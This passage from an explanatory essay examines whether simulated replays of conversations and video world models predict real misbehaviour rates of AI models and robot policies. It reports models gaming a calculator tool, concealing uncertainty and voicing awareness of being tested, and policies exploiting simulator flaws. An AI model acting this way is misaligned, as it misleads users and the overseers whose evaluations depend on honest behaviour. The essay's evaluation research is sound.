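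Testing whether passing a discriminator predicts accurate misbehaviour rates would require measuring both on the same traffic, at several levels of realism. The programming experiment already provides these levels, because Williams and colleagues added the aids for the simulating model separately and in combination. For each version, they could have a released model replay its own sessions, then report the judge's advantage and the error in each misbehaviour rate. If the errors shrank steadily as the judge's advantage fell, including for behaviours not used to tune the simulation, a small advantage would be evidence of accurate forecasts. Otherwise, developers would have to check each rate directly.

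Some evidence suggests a link between realism and accurate prediction of misbehaviour rates. According to OpenAI, when GPT-5.4 replayed its own programming sessions with the full set of aids, its misbehaviour rates were just about within the error bars of the real ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, simulated endings won 42 per cent of comparisons, and the simulation showed an increase in serious misbehaviour over GPT-5.5 similar in size to the one OpenAI saw when it monitored real use by staff. Each case covers only one level of realism, so neither can show whether a less realistic simulation would have predicted misbehaviour less accurately.

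OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that two measures of realism can give different results. In 54,218 replayed programming tasks, simulated endings won 42.6 per cent of comparisons, almost the same share as for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of the tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol on the same tasks and 0.76 per cent in the original sessions.

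OpenAI considers the win rate more informative because the original sessions came from a mix of other models, which may voice suspicion less often. This is a fair reason not to use 0.76 per cent as the baseline, but we still don't know how often Astra suspects a test in real work. OpenAI could measure that now that the model is in use. Tool errors may be part of the explanation. A commenter on the forum version of Williams and colleagues' paper says that errors and unexpected file changes make models suspect a test in both real and simulated sessions.

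The same replay produced 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. The difference is too large to be due to chance, and it remained when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had voiced suspicion. This supports the claim that Astra misbehaves less than Sol in these simulations. The win rate of 42.6 per cent adds little support, because it implies an advantage of at least 0.077, which is more than a hundred times Astra's rate of serious misbehaviour.

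### Failures too rare to appear

A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing a failure that happens once in ten million. Williams and colleagues state this limit, and OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. This would still miss failures that come from abilities the new model has and the old one lacked, because nobody has yet had the conversations that would trigger them.

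Finding a new kind of misbehaviour is harder than measuring a known one. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of the simulated conversations would have found it before release. In GPT-5.4's real conversations, the search found no new kind of misbehaviour. If the search reliably detects anything that occurs at least ten times, a new kind is unlikely to have been more common than 3 in 100,000. The evidence that it is this reliable comes from one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

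### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside researchers can't replay private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Five newer OpenAI models each wrote new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations.

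The forecasts were usable but weaker. Their correlation with the real rates was 0.65, and 95 per cent were within a factor of 11. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

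Errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely tied to tools and long tasks as for the others. This is unsurprising, since two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent were just a greeting. Still, GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking on WildChat at about the same rate as in real deployment, so even old conversations can elicit faults specific to a new model.

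Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error on dishonest and similar behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error on concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a grader shown only a confident answer can't tell that the model was uncertain.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from four companies by how often a judge found a fault in their replies to WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri's invented audits, the two methods agreed on the order of 53 out of 55 pairs. Judges easily recognise Petri's audits as invented, so transcripts can fail a realism test and still produce much the same ranking as the openings of real conversations. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may mostly reflect general quality, such as how often a model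 makes things up. Nobody has compared either ranking with real misbehaviour rates at all four companies.

### Robots in generated video

Robot researchers face the same problem, since real trials are slow and tests of dangerous situations can hurt someone. Many now test a robot's policy, the program that turns camera images into movements, inside a video model. The video model takes the policy's movement and generates what the cameras would show next. The policy responds to the generated images with another movement, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Here P is the outcome of real trials and Q is the outcome of generated ones.

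*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that a world model used as a simulator ranked policies correctly, although it had trouble generating realistic contact with objects. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test at Google DeepMind, with eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot, five tasks and more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but success rates were lower in simulation than in the real trials. The simulated trials lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

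Papers on later simulators report high correlations between predicted and real success rates: 0.88 in *PlayWorld* (2026), 0.95 in *ProWorld* (2026) and 0.989 in *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026). *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983, but it tested only six policies, with 90 sessions each, so a 95 per cent interval for that correlation runs from about 0.85 to 0.998. Its test was also easier than a full simulation, because the video model received the policy's whole sequence of movements and the policy never had to respond to generated images.

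A high correlation doesn't show that the predicted failure rates are right. Suppose three policies fail in 10, 5 and 1 per cent of real trials, and a simulator predicts 1, 0.5 and 0.1 per cent. The correlation is perfect, but each predicted rate is a tenth of the real one. The simulator's predictions are good enough for choosing the best policy but not for deciding whether that policy is safe to use.

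Simulators do err in this direction. A video model trained mostly on successful demonstrations may show an object in the gripper after the robot has fumbled it. *PlayWorld* and *ProWorld* both describe such imagined successes, which inflate the predicted success rate and hide real failures. *ProWorld* addresses this by including simulated failures in the training data. The DeepMind simulator predicted too low a success rate overall, which is a safer error, but a simulator that errs this way can still miss particular failures because it never generates them.

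*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) examined which measures of realism correlate with correct predictions, using entries from more than 100 teams in a public competition. People scored each generated trial from 0 to 3, with two points for the right outcome and one for convincing video. Measures of visual fidelity had an average correlation of 0.78 with this score, partly because the score itself rewards convincing video.

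Several measures of realism correlated negatively with the score. The correlation was −0.45 for steadiness of the background and −0.42 for steadiness of colour and texture. A simulator that ignores the robot's movements and shows a still picture does very well on both measures but predicts nothing. For an AI judge's ratings of how physically realistic the robot's contact with objects looked, the correlation was −0.11, which Ma and colleagues attribute to current models' poor physical judgement. They also found that some video models looked plausible for a few seconds and then lost track of objects as errors built up, so a realism score for short clips is little help in predicting the outcome of a long task.

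Agreement on familiar policies may also fail to carry over to new ones. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on known policies may misrank one that reaches unfamiliar situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation. Selecting policies by their simulated scores makes such exploitation more likely, because it tends to favor policies that benefit from these flaws.

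Choromanski and colleagues also used their simulator to look for dangers by editing hazards into pictures of the robot's workspace and watching what the policy did. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand next to the block. When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors lying on the keyboard. The real robot did the same when the team rebuilt both scenes with props.

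These results show that a simulator can find real hazards, but they don't show how often those hazards occur. These studies ran too few real trials to check a low failure rate. At 95 per cent confidence, a policy that succeeds in all of 20 real trials, the number per policy in *PlayWorld*, could still fail up to 14 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds in all of 90 could fail up to 3.3 per cent.
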